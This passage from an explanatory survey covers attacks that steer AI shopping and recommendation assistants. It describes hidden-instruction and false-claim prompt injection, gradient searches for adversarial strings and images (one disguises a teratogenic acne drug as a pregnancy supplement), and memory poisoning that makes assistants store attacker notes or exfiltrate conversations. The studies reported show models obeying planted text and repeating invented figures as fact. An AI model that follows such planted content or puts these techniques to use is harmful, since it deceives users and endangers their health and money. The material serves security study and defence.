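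- Both stay honest: R = 1/2
- He attacks alone: T = p + (1 − p)/2 − c
- Only his rival attacks: S = (1 − p)/2
- Both attack: Q = βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c

Suppose that p = 0.6, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4. The table gives seller A's payoff first and seller B's second.

| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| A attacks | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.34 |

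If B stays honest, A gets 0.75 by attacking and 0.50 by staying honest. If B attacks, A gets 0.34 by attacking and 0.20 by staying honest. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they both attack and get 0.34 each, when they would each have got 0.50 if both had stayed honest.

Sellers meet in the same market again and again, however, so fear of retaliation might keep them honest. Suppose that each seller stays honest until the other attacks, and from then on attacks in every period. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned in the next period, so that a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Permanent honesty is worth R/(1 − δ), while attacking is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

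δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

In the example, δ must be at least 0.61, or at least 0.83 if the rival retaliates only once and then cooperates again. The threshold also rises, to 0.70, if the attacker pays the cost only once, which is more realistic for a hidden paragraph that stays on a page for years. When sellers differ, the one with the cheapest or most effective attack is the most tempted to use it, and can end the cooperation for everyone.

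Hu's most surprising result is that a better defence can encourage attacks. Take a seller with δ = 0.6, for whom permanent honesty is worth 1.25 in total:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Total value of attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.21 | Honesty |
| 60% | 1.26 | Attack |
| 30% | 1.23 | Honesty |

Very effective attacks do so much damage once both sellers use them that neither wants to start. A defence that cut the attacks' success rate from 90% to 60% would therefore make attacking worthwhile.

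A cap on the success rate may also achieve nothing. If the seller can choose how strong an attack to make, and the cost is the same for all of them, his best success rate is

p* = (1 − δ)/(2δ(1 − β))

In the example, the attacker's best attack succeeds 56% of the time. Capping the success rate at 60% leaves that attack available, so his incentive stays the same. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". Honesty would be more profitable for him only if the cap were below about 38%.

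These results depend on the doubtful assumptions that the rival's retaliation is just as effective as the original attack and that each seller knows when the other has attacked. Hu points out that the second assumption favours cooperation, since sellers can't reliably punish attacks they can't see. The model is a good reason not to judge a defence by the success rate alone, but it does not predict what real sellers will do.

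Honest optimisation can also leave most sellers no better off when their competitors do it too. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods of rewriting pages for AI search while varying how many competitors used them. Most methods had little effect, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted them. Conventional methods of moving a page higher among the model's sources worked much better.

### The Injection Paradox

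An attack can also backfire. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave language models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking, to see how often a little-known product, the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, would be in the top two. Four of the documents were about Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them, a blog review.

Paeng tested seven models, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and made three main versions of the review. The first added persuasion that could pass as normal writing: an emotional story, signs of being up to date and an unfounded claim that the product was number one. The second added only a hidden instruction to recommend the earbuds. The third combined both, added a sensational opening and tripled the review's length. The table shows how often the earbuds made the top two in the four models he tested with the instruction alone.

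| Model | Original review | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The hidden instruction more than doubled the rate in GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 54% to 8% in Opus. The rate also rose in the other three OpenAI models, all from the GPT-5 family, when Paeng combined the instruction with a longer review. In GPT-5.4, for example, it rose from 24% to 82%.

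Plain persuasion still worked on Claude, raising the rate from 26% to 70% in Sonnet and from 14% to 37% in Haiku. The rise in Opus, from 54% to 66%, was small enough to be chance. Inventing a number-one ranking therefore worked better on these models than giving them orders.

To check whether Opus was ignoring the altered review, Paeng replaced it with a review of a different brand, leaving three documents about Edifier. Opus then recommended the earbuds 28% of the time. With the combined version of the altered review in place, Opus never recommended them in 50 trials, even though the same three honest documents were there, so the altered review was worse for Edifier than no review.

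This comparison uses the combined version, but Opus was also below the 28% mark with the instruction alone, at 8%. The evidence from Sonnet is weaker because it recommended the earbuds 8% of the time both with the review removed and with the instruction alone, as expected if it had just disregarded the review.

The models put other brands in Edifier's place and never refused to answer or left a gap in the ranking. When Paeng moved the tampering to a document about Apple's earbuds, Edifier's rate hardly changed, so the models had not lost trust in the whole collection. He suggests that the models lower their trust in the brand, but concedes that a cruder reaction to its name would produce the same results.

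In one test, Paeng required Opus to check each document for hidden instructions before ranking the products. Opus found the instruction every time, and in 96% of trials it said it would judge the products on their merits, but it still put the earbuds in the top two only 4% of the time. Telling Opus to base its choice on specifications such as battery life and noise cancellation raised the rate to 36%, still below the original 54%.

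The result raises the possibility of sabotage. A saboteur could plant an obvious hidden instruction in Edifier's favour on a review site. Edifier might then disappear from the recommendations, and its staff would find nothing wrong with the company's own pages. Penalising a seller for cheating may be reasonable, but a model can't determine from the text alone whether the seller wrote it.

Paeng describes this as a technical possibility, and his evidence supports no more than that. He worked alone, in Korean, on one type of product, with 50 or 100 trials for each result. Zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. He repeated the combined attack with two better-known brands. In Opus, Apple's rate fell from 76% to 42%, but the fall in Samsung's, from 34% to 20%, could be chance. He also put the documents straight into the context, so the experiment didn't test retrieval,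 where a real attack might fail.

He attributes the effect to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible for Sonnet and Opus, but Haiku had the same general type of training and showed no clear drop. OpenAI trains its models for safety too, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

### Why plain claims beat commands

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, also found that claims worked better than commands on Claude, this time with real businesses and pages. They made four requests, including one for hotels in a European capital and one for wildlife tours in a regional city, and saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found. For each request and model, they picked a business to promote and edited a local copy of one page that mentioned it. The model then received the full set of pages in the same order.

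A second language model wrote the edits. It could see the resulting ranking and try again, up to 20 times. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, such as visible claims, hidden instructions or text in image descriptions. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. With the original pages, it never came first in 160 attempts. When the researchers reran the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time (94% for Haiku and 58% for Sonnet).

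The overall success rate of 50% partly reflects how Caville and colleagues chose the techniques. They tried all 23 on the first two requests, where 43.5% of trials succeeded, and used only the eight most promising on the other two. Repeated attempts also raised the rate, since under 10% of trials succeeded at the first attempt.

Visible ranking claims and made-up lists succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions succeeded in 2 of 12. The samples are small, but claims also moved businesses further up the ranking than instructions did when the researchers put them in link and image descriptions. Sonnet sometimes detected an instruction and named the page it came from. It had more trouble detecting false claims, which look like ordinary web content.

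One trial shows how the attacking model learned what to write. Sonnet had left a tour operator out of its top three, and general praise earned the operator only an honourable mention. Sonnet was citing specific review scores for the competitors, so the attacking model invented similar scores for the operator. The operator rose to second place, though Sonnet described it as "claiming to be" top-rated. Repeating the claim across many links made the operator drop out of the ranking again. When the attacking model used the claim selectively again, the operator came first and Sonnet stated the invented figures as fact.

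The study covers two models from one company and eight combinations of model and request. The attacker was free to lie, so the results do not show how well truthful advertising would have worked. But they are much better evidence than the 2024 experiments were that a seller can steer a recommendation without giving the model instructions.

### Agents that offer recommendations unasked

A proactive agent uses what it knows about someone to suggest things without being asked, and it may know about needs that a product's seller does not. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller could exploit this using only text attached to their own product. The text gave the agent general instructions to favour the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent matched the product to the user, so the seller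 never saw any private information.

GPT-5 was the agent, and six language models played the users. The researchers ran the experiment in three existing test environments for proactive agents and measured how often the user approved the seller's product.

| Environment | Neutral text | Text with instructions | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
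| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Matching the product to the user made the biggest difference. In PARE, with GPT-5 as both agent and user, approval was 43.8% when the text only told the agent to favour the product. Adding the instruction to match the product to the user raised approval to 79.9%, while adding the offer of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. More detail did not make up for a lack of matching. In a separate test, simulated users accepted 60.5% of long proposals without matching and 90.7% of matched proposals about a third as long.

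The gain in PARE is large partly because, with neutral text, the agent almost never used the customer's private notes to support a recommendation. In ProPerSim, which supplies such information automatically, the matching instruction added only 4.9 points. A seller might therefore gain less from steering a well-designed agent that already personalises its advice.

Wang and colleagues also ran longer conversations in which the simulated user could object or hesitate. The goals included getting the user to attend an event or take on unpaid work. The user gave full approval in 2 of the 25 tasks without the planted text and in 6 with it. The simulated user was a language model, and real people might be harder or easier to persuade. The products also always met the user's main requirements, so the study shows that a seller can influence a choice between plausible options, but not that he can sell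 people something useless.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an experiment called ABxLab, in which changes in price, ratings and product order had large and predictable effects on what AI shopping agents chose. Sellers can legitimately influence these agents by, for example, lowering a price, but it is harder to judge whether generative engine optimisation (GEO) is legitimate.

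Search companies accept some attempts to steer AI answers. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines in February 2026 and now treats generative engine optimization (GEO) as a normal activity. The guidelines recommend stating facts directly, keeping each page to one topic and putting essential information near the top. They forbid prompt injection and "artificially engineered language" meant to trigger citations. Site owners who follow the recommendations are also trying to get cited, so the distinction must depend on the methods they use.

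Google counts attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine as spam. It added this clarification on 15 May 2026 without making any new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Its rules already banned text hidden from human visitors to influence rankings, such as white words on a white background. They allow text that only screen readers pick up, if it is there to help people who use screen readers.

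One possible test for manipulation is the writer's purpose. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking manipulation, has a language model judge whether text is meant to influence an AI ranking or to describe the item to a human reader. This catches commands and gibberish, but a sentence can serve both purposes. One of the benchmark's attacks prompts a model to make a product rank first by writing natural copy that describes specific benefits and contains no instructions to the ranking AI. If the benefits are real, the copy is also useful to human buyers.

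Another test is the effect on the user. *SafeGEO* (2026) tested 600 recommendation cases in which sellers' pages were rewritten to promote flawed products. The rewriting raised the share of cases with the flawed product in the top three by up to 83.2 percentage points, and increased recommendations that broke one of the user's firm requirements by up to 63.8 points. If someone asks for a waterproof camera and gets one that isn't, the harm is clear whatever the seller intended. But this test needs a known requirement, and many choices between decent products come down to taste.

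It is easier to judge whether text is hidden or false than why it was written. A seller who hides text from people or uses it to give the assistant orders is engaging in manipulation, even if every word about the product is true. Buyers cannot assess hidden text, and the seller has no authority to give the assistant orders. An invented review score is deception even if buyers can see it. Paeng's unfounded number-one ranking and the tour operator's fake figures are therefore both deceptive, though neither is a prompt injection in the narrow sense.

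Truthful, visible text that happens to suit a model's tendencies is acceptable, but some cases are harder to judge. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Search companies encourage site owners to match their pages to what people search for. A system could check whether the phones are the cheapest, while "best" is ordinary sales talk that human readers know not to take at face value, but a model might.

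AI shopping agents penalise products marked as sponsored, according to research summarised in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), so a seller who discloses advertising may lose sales to one who disguises it as a review. *Advertising to Agents* compares the wider problem to markets in which buyers can't judge quality before they buy. If an agent can't verify product descriptions, those descriptions can become useless for judging which product is better.

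## Optimised strings and altered images

An invented review score can sway a shopping assistant because of its meaning, and it might sway a human buyer too. Other inputs steer a model through patterns that mean nothing to a reader. An attacker finds them with a program that tests many small changes and keeps those that push the model towards the answer he wants. The result may be a string of odd words in a product listing, or a photograph that looks normal to people but that an assistant describes as something else.

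### Adversarial examples

Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Someone has changed it slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong, although the change would not mislead a person. Let x be the original page or image, q the user's question, y* the answer the attacker wants and δ the change. The attacker looks for the δ that makes his answer most probable:

maximise P(y* | q, x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

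The limit ε keeps the change δ small. For a page, x + δ is the text with some tokens added or replaced, and ε limits how many. For an image, ε is usually the most that any pixel value may change.

Early work on adversarial examples mostly concerned programs that classify images. In 2017 Jia and Liang applied the idea to systems that answer questions about a passage. They added one sentence to the passage that resembled the question but was about something else, and the systems often took their answer from it. In 2019 Wallace and co-authors described universal triggers, short strings of tokens that cause a system to make the same error whatever text they are added to. One trigger made a system answer most "why" questions with the same violent phrase. In 2024 Kumar and Lakkaraju used a similar search to find strings that raise a product's rank in a language model's recommendations.

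### Searching for a string

Kumar and Lakkaraju's method is one of the three gradient-based attacks that Yin and colleagues tested on shopping listings. The attacker wants a list of recommendations that starts with his product. In outline, the search works like this:

1. The attacker adds a row of arbitrary tokens to his listing, 30 of them in these tests.
2. He runs the model and computes the probability that its answer will begin with his product.
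3. He computes the gradient, which estimates how that probability would change if he replaced each token with another.
4. He tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best.
5. He repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker targeting a closed model such as ChatGPT has to run the search on an open model and hope that the string transfers, or works on the closed model too. It may not, because the search exploits quirks of one set of parameters, and another model may split the same characters into different tokens. Yin and colleagues ran the search on the model they were attacking, so their results do not show how well such strings transfer.

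The search selects strings for their effect on the model, so they need not make sense. Changing individual words often makes a text less fluent, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. A filter can therefore look for text that is very improbable under a language model. But detectors miss some strings. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 80.6% on Kumar and Lakkaraju's method but only 5.8% and 1.0% on two methods from 2025. The shopping tests showed that such strings also make a page less likely to be retrieved.

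Images give the search more freedom than text, because a pixel can become slightly lighter or darker, while a token can only be replaced by a different token, which a reader may notice.

### Words that override a picture

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the user's question. Many systems use an encoder trained with CLIP, a method that learns from captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings.

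CLIP encoders also respond to words inside the picture. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, credits Goh and co-authors with discovering in 2021 that a misleading label could override what a picture showed, which researchers call a typographic attack. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found components of the encoder that give written words too much weight. Adjusting these components, without further training, made several vision-language models more accurate on pictures containing misleading text.

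In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, then asked again with the word covered.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
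| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the last model was following the note more often than the picture. All three LLaVA models use the same image encoder, which suggests that a larger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the word on the note was always one of the two possible answers. A model asked to describe the image might just mention a clock with a note beside it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and even then the best of them made few mistakes.

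### Pictures that slant the answer

Changes to a picture's pixels can be much harder to notice than a visible note in it. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and papers give the size of a change as a fraction of that range. With a limit of 8/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128.

A simplified calculation shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose that a model's score for "this is a dog" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight were either 0.001 or −0.001. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker moves each one by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by

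150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.012. Real models are not weighted sums, but the attacker still gains by coordinating very many tiny changes.

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* used this freedom to control the slant of an answer. For example, a user might show an assistant a chart of a share price and ask whether to buy. The attacker wants an answer that describes the chart correctly but is too optimistic. An ordinary adversarial example could make the assistant describe a different picture, but the user would notice.

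For each of 15 images, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with the chosen slant. They then searched for pixel changes that made those answers more probable:

minimise the sum over i of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here qᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its slanted answer and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The researchers used 40% of the questions for the search and tested on the rest, since a real attacker would not know what the user would ask. The table gives results for MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, with ‖δ‖∞ limited to 32/255. The middle column gives the results when the researchers openly asked the model for the slant.

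| Slant of the answer | Original image | Original image and open request | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Negative | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Republican | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Democratic | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| Advertises an investment scheme | 0% | 36% | 51% |

ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture. The attack was less reliable on LLaVA, where an image altered to produce negative answers raised their share only from 3% to 5%.

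The altered images worked on several other open models but not on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, images designed to produce positive answers lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and images designed to produce negative answers raised the share of negative answers only from 5% to 6%. A limit of 32/255 is also large, and the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26% when the limit was halved to 16/255. The experiments show that hidden changes to an image can slant the answers of some open models, but not that this would work on a leading commercial assistant.

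### Making a model recognise the wrong thing

It is easier to make a commercial model mistake one thing for another, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Their method ignores the answer and works on the embedding. The attacker chooses a target, either another picture or a phrase, and alters his image until an encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as the target. He can't inspect the encoder inside ChatGPT or Claude, so he uses several public CLIP encoders, f₁ to fₖ, as stand-ins:

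maximise the sum over i of sim(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(target)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The function sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The attacker does not need to know the user's question, because the altered image should resemble the target whatever the user asks. The researchers argue that such images transfer well because different encoders learn similar representations of what a picture shows. Pictures that work as hidden instructions transfer less reliably, which fits the earlier failure on GPT-4o.

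In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events, including the moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news", with changes limited to 8/255. They then asked six models whether the events were real. The share of answers calling an event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, and was 67.5% for GPT-5.4. These rates may overstate the deception. When asked about the moon landing, ChatGPT said the photograph looked altered or synthetic, and it had been altered.

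The experiments on products don't have this problem. Shown a $50 watch and a $440 Casio, every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheap watch to match a Rolex, every model recommended the cheap one. They could also harm a competitor. When they altered a picture of an Apple Watch to match a toy watch made of candy, most models stopped recommending the Apple Watch, even with a limit of 4/255 on the alteration.

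A mistake about a medicine would be more dangerous. The researchers took a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and altered it to match a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models said in all five attempts that the product was safe to take during pregnancy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. This attack needed a limit of 32/255 because the package had writing on it, which models read well.

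In these cases the model gives an honest answer about the wrong object. Training it to resist injections and jailbreaks does not help, because it has not followed a planted instruction or broken a safety rule. Searching for the image online may not help either. When researchers searched Google with a photograph of Donald Trump that they had altered to match Elon Musk, the results were about Musk.

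With this method, however, an attacker can only change what the model recognises, so he needs a target for which the model's honest answer is the one he wants. No picture would make a model with web access state that a particular celebrity died today. Hiding something is also easier than replacing it with a chosen alternative. In 90 attempts to pass one famous person off as another, four models failed to recognise the real person 84% to 96% of the time but named the intended one only 22% to 54% of the time.

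A long answer can reveal the manipulation. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes over new ones but called them Air Jordans, the target the researchers had used. The researchers also concede that the changes can leave visible traces in high-resolution images, even at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or 8/255.

### How small a change is enough

More elaborate methods succeed more often. One of them, M-Attack, matches small crops of the image to crops of the target instead of comparing whole images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced the method and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack depends on using several encoders together. With only one, it succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash, according to *DarkLLM* (2026).

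Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients for two overlapping crops pointed in almost unrelated directions, so each step undid some of the progress of the last. Averaging the gradients over ten crops and adding pictures similar to the target raised the attack's success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

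In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) concentrated the changes where they would matter most. To find those places, they covered parts of a picture with grey squares, asked a model what the picture showed, and noted which squares changed the answer most. Each image took 121 questions, which cost 15 to 21 US cents. The table gives the success rates of both methods for three limits.

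| Model | Source | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 1% | 5% | 70% |
| Three GPT-6 models | Zhao and colleagues | at most 20% | 44–51% | 60–76% |

The highest success rates come from image changes at least twice as large as those that can leave visible traces. They also depend on a generous definition of success. A language model rated the similarity between the description of the altured image and a description of the target from 0 to 1, and any score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.7, their success rate fell from 97% to 45% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 11% on Claude. Human judges mostly agreed with the verdicts at 0.3, so the models usually got the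 general subject of the target but often not the details. That may be enough to pass off a cheap watch as a luxury one, but not to plant a precise false statement.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, and 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On Claude, its success rate rose from 9% on Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Success rates also vary widely among small open models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports rates above 45% on Granite Vision and around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

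These methods need a separate search for every image, which took Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy about three to nine minutes each. A universal trigger would avoid that. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes one that changes 7 of the 577 patches into which a model divides a picture, and produces a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. Parekh tested it on captioning models, not on general assistants.

An image may also be compressed or resized before it reaches a model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that JPEG compression made little difference to their attack. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut the success rate on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%, though it also blurs the picture. They then uploaded 100 altered images by hand to the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 92% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 79% for the same version of the attack in their main test. The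 figure may be higher because they selected the images for the website test, but the result shows that whatever processing these websites applied did not stop the attack.

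## Instructions stored in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store an attacker's statement in its notes. The stored statement can affect later conversations, whereas an altered picture affects only the conversation in which someone shows it to the assistant.

### How assistants keep notes

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it saves notes as text and adds them to the context of later conversations. Microsoft's examples of what assistants save include a preferred writing style, details of past projects, and rules such as always citing sources.

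*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that assistants save notes to memory. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model itself can call a memory tool during the conversation. In other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Systems also differ in how they retrieve notes. ChatGPT puts all of its saved notes into the context, while other systems search for notes similar to the new question or use a second model to choose the relevant ones.

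Coding agents also keep notes in ordinary text files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. The user or the agent can edit these files.

An assistant gives more weight to a sentence saved in its memory than to one on a page it reads once, partly because of where the saved sentence appears. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT for its system prompt and found the saved memories at the end of it. A sentence on a web page reaches the assistant as tool output, but once saved, it appears alongside the operator's instructions and looks like something the user said. The note usually doesn't show that a stranger wrote it. An assistant also has good reason to doubt a seller's claim that his product is the best, but not a note saying that the user prefers that product.

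### From a summary button to a recommendation

Microsoft's report of February 2026 gave the name "AI Recommendation Poisoning" to a promotional use of memory. The attack goes like this:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. The button links to an assistant's website, and the link contains a prompt.
2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens with the prompt already filled in, asking it to summarise the article and to remember the company as a trusted source.
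3. The assistant writes the summary and saves the note.
4. Weeks later the reader asks for advice, the note enters the context, and the assistant favours the company.

Microsoft demonstrated the first three steps with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. For the fourth step, it gave only a hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a large contract with a cloud provider his assistant recommended.

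Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures cover only attempts, so they don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone later got different advice. Microsoft said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot.

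All 31 were real businesses, including a security company. Some used the prompt to store a paragraph of marketing copy. They needed no technical skill, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons. Its promoters call such tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Several of the prompts came from health and finance sites, where biased advice could do real harm. Microsoft also pointed out that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site might also trust what strangers post there.

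### Rehberger's demonstrations

The summary button requires a click, and the assistant then treats the prompt as the user's own words. Rehberger had already shown that a document could add to ChatGPT's memory without any such prompt. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes he tried after OpenAI introduced the memory feature. When he referred to a Google document in a conversation, ChatGPT saved every bullet point in it as a memory. An uploaded image also worked. A web page failed at first and later worked only some of the time, with tricks such as having ChatGPT make a picture before saving the memory.

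Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. He reported this to OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. In September, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described a stored instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app send every later conversation to an outside server. By then OpenAI had blocked the route used to send the data out, but a website could still write memories.

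### Tests on the models of 2026

Early academic attacks often assumed too much. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that in work such as AgentPoison, the attacker needed direct access to the memory store or to the agent itself. Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attacker only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to save the false memory, the system has to retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model has to act on it:

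P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

The study used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, such as a claim that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. One language model wrote the planted text and another criticised its failures, until this produced a template that worked in many different documents. The table covers the 500 memories meant to change what an assistant says. The last column gives the share of later conversations on a related subject in which the model followed the false memory, when that memory was in its context.

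| Model | Written by the model itself | Written by a separate program | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 85% |

A second model chose which memories to retrieve, and it picked the false one for 90% to 95% of related questions. For GPT-5.5, the formula gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, success across the six models ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% on related questions and was at most 1% on unrelated ones. The low rate on unrelated questions offers little protection against a seller, who only needs the memory to be retrieved when someone is shopping.

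Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to plant a memory in, but once a memory was planted, it used it more often than either GPT model did. It resisted saving the note but had little reason to doubt one already in its memory. The product around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's.

These rates depend on a carefully optimised attack. A simpler one, disguised as a user's review, succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on the two GPT models and Claude, but 62% to 79% of the time on the other three models when they wrote their own notes. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. Because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, these trials show that the attack works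 on real products but not how often. The companies have since released newer models.

### What happens after the note is saved

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted instructions through longer series of tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna read one planted instruction in its first task and then did ordinary work, starting each task with a fresh context and its saved notes. The attacker wanted the agent to take an action, such as forwarding the user's invoices to him. The researchers compared five memory systems over 93 series of tasks, first with a plain instruction and then with one optimised against each system.

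| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Series affected, plain | Series affected, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

The first three columns of figures are for the plain instruction. A series counted as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, so most of the difference arose after saving. Graphiti stores whole episodes but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In one case it had kept the planted text word for word but did not return it. Mem0 extracts facts before saving anything, which may be why it lost the instruction more often.

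An agent that obeys a planted note it retrieves may then save a record of what it did, so the next search finds two notes supporting the attacker's request. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make the request look like an established practice.

The attack succeeds less often when the memory also holds harmless notes. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tasks. With Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the task series, which were longer than those in the table.

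### Rules planted in an agent's files

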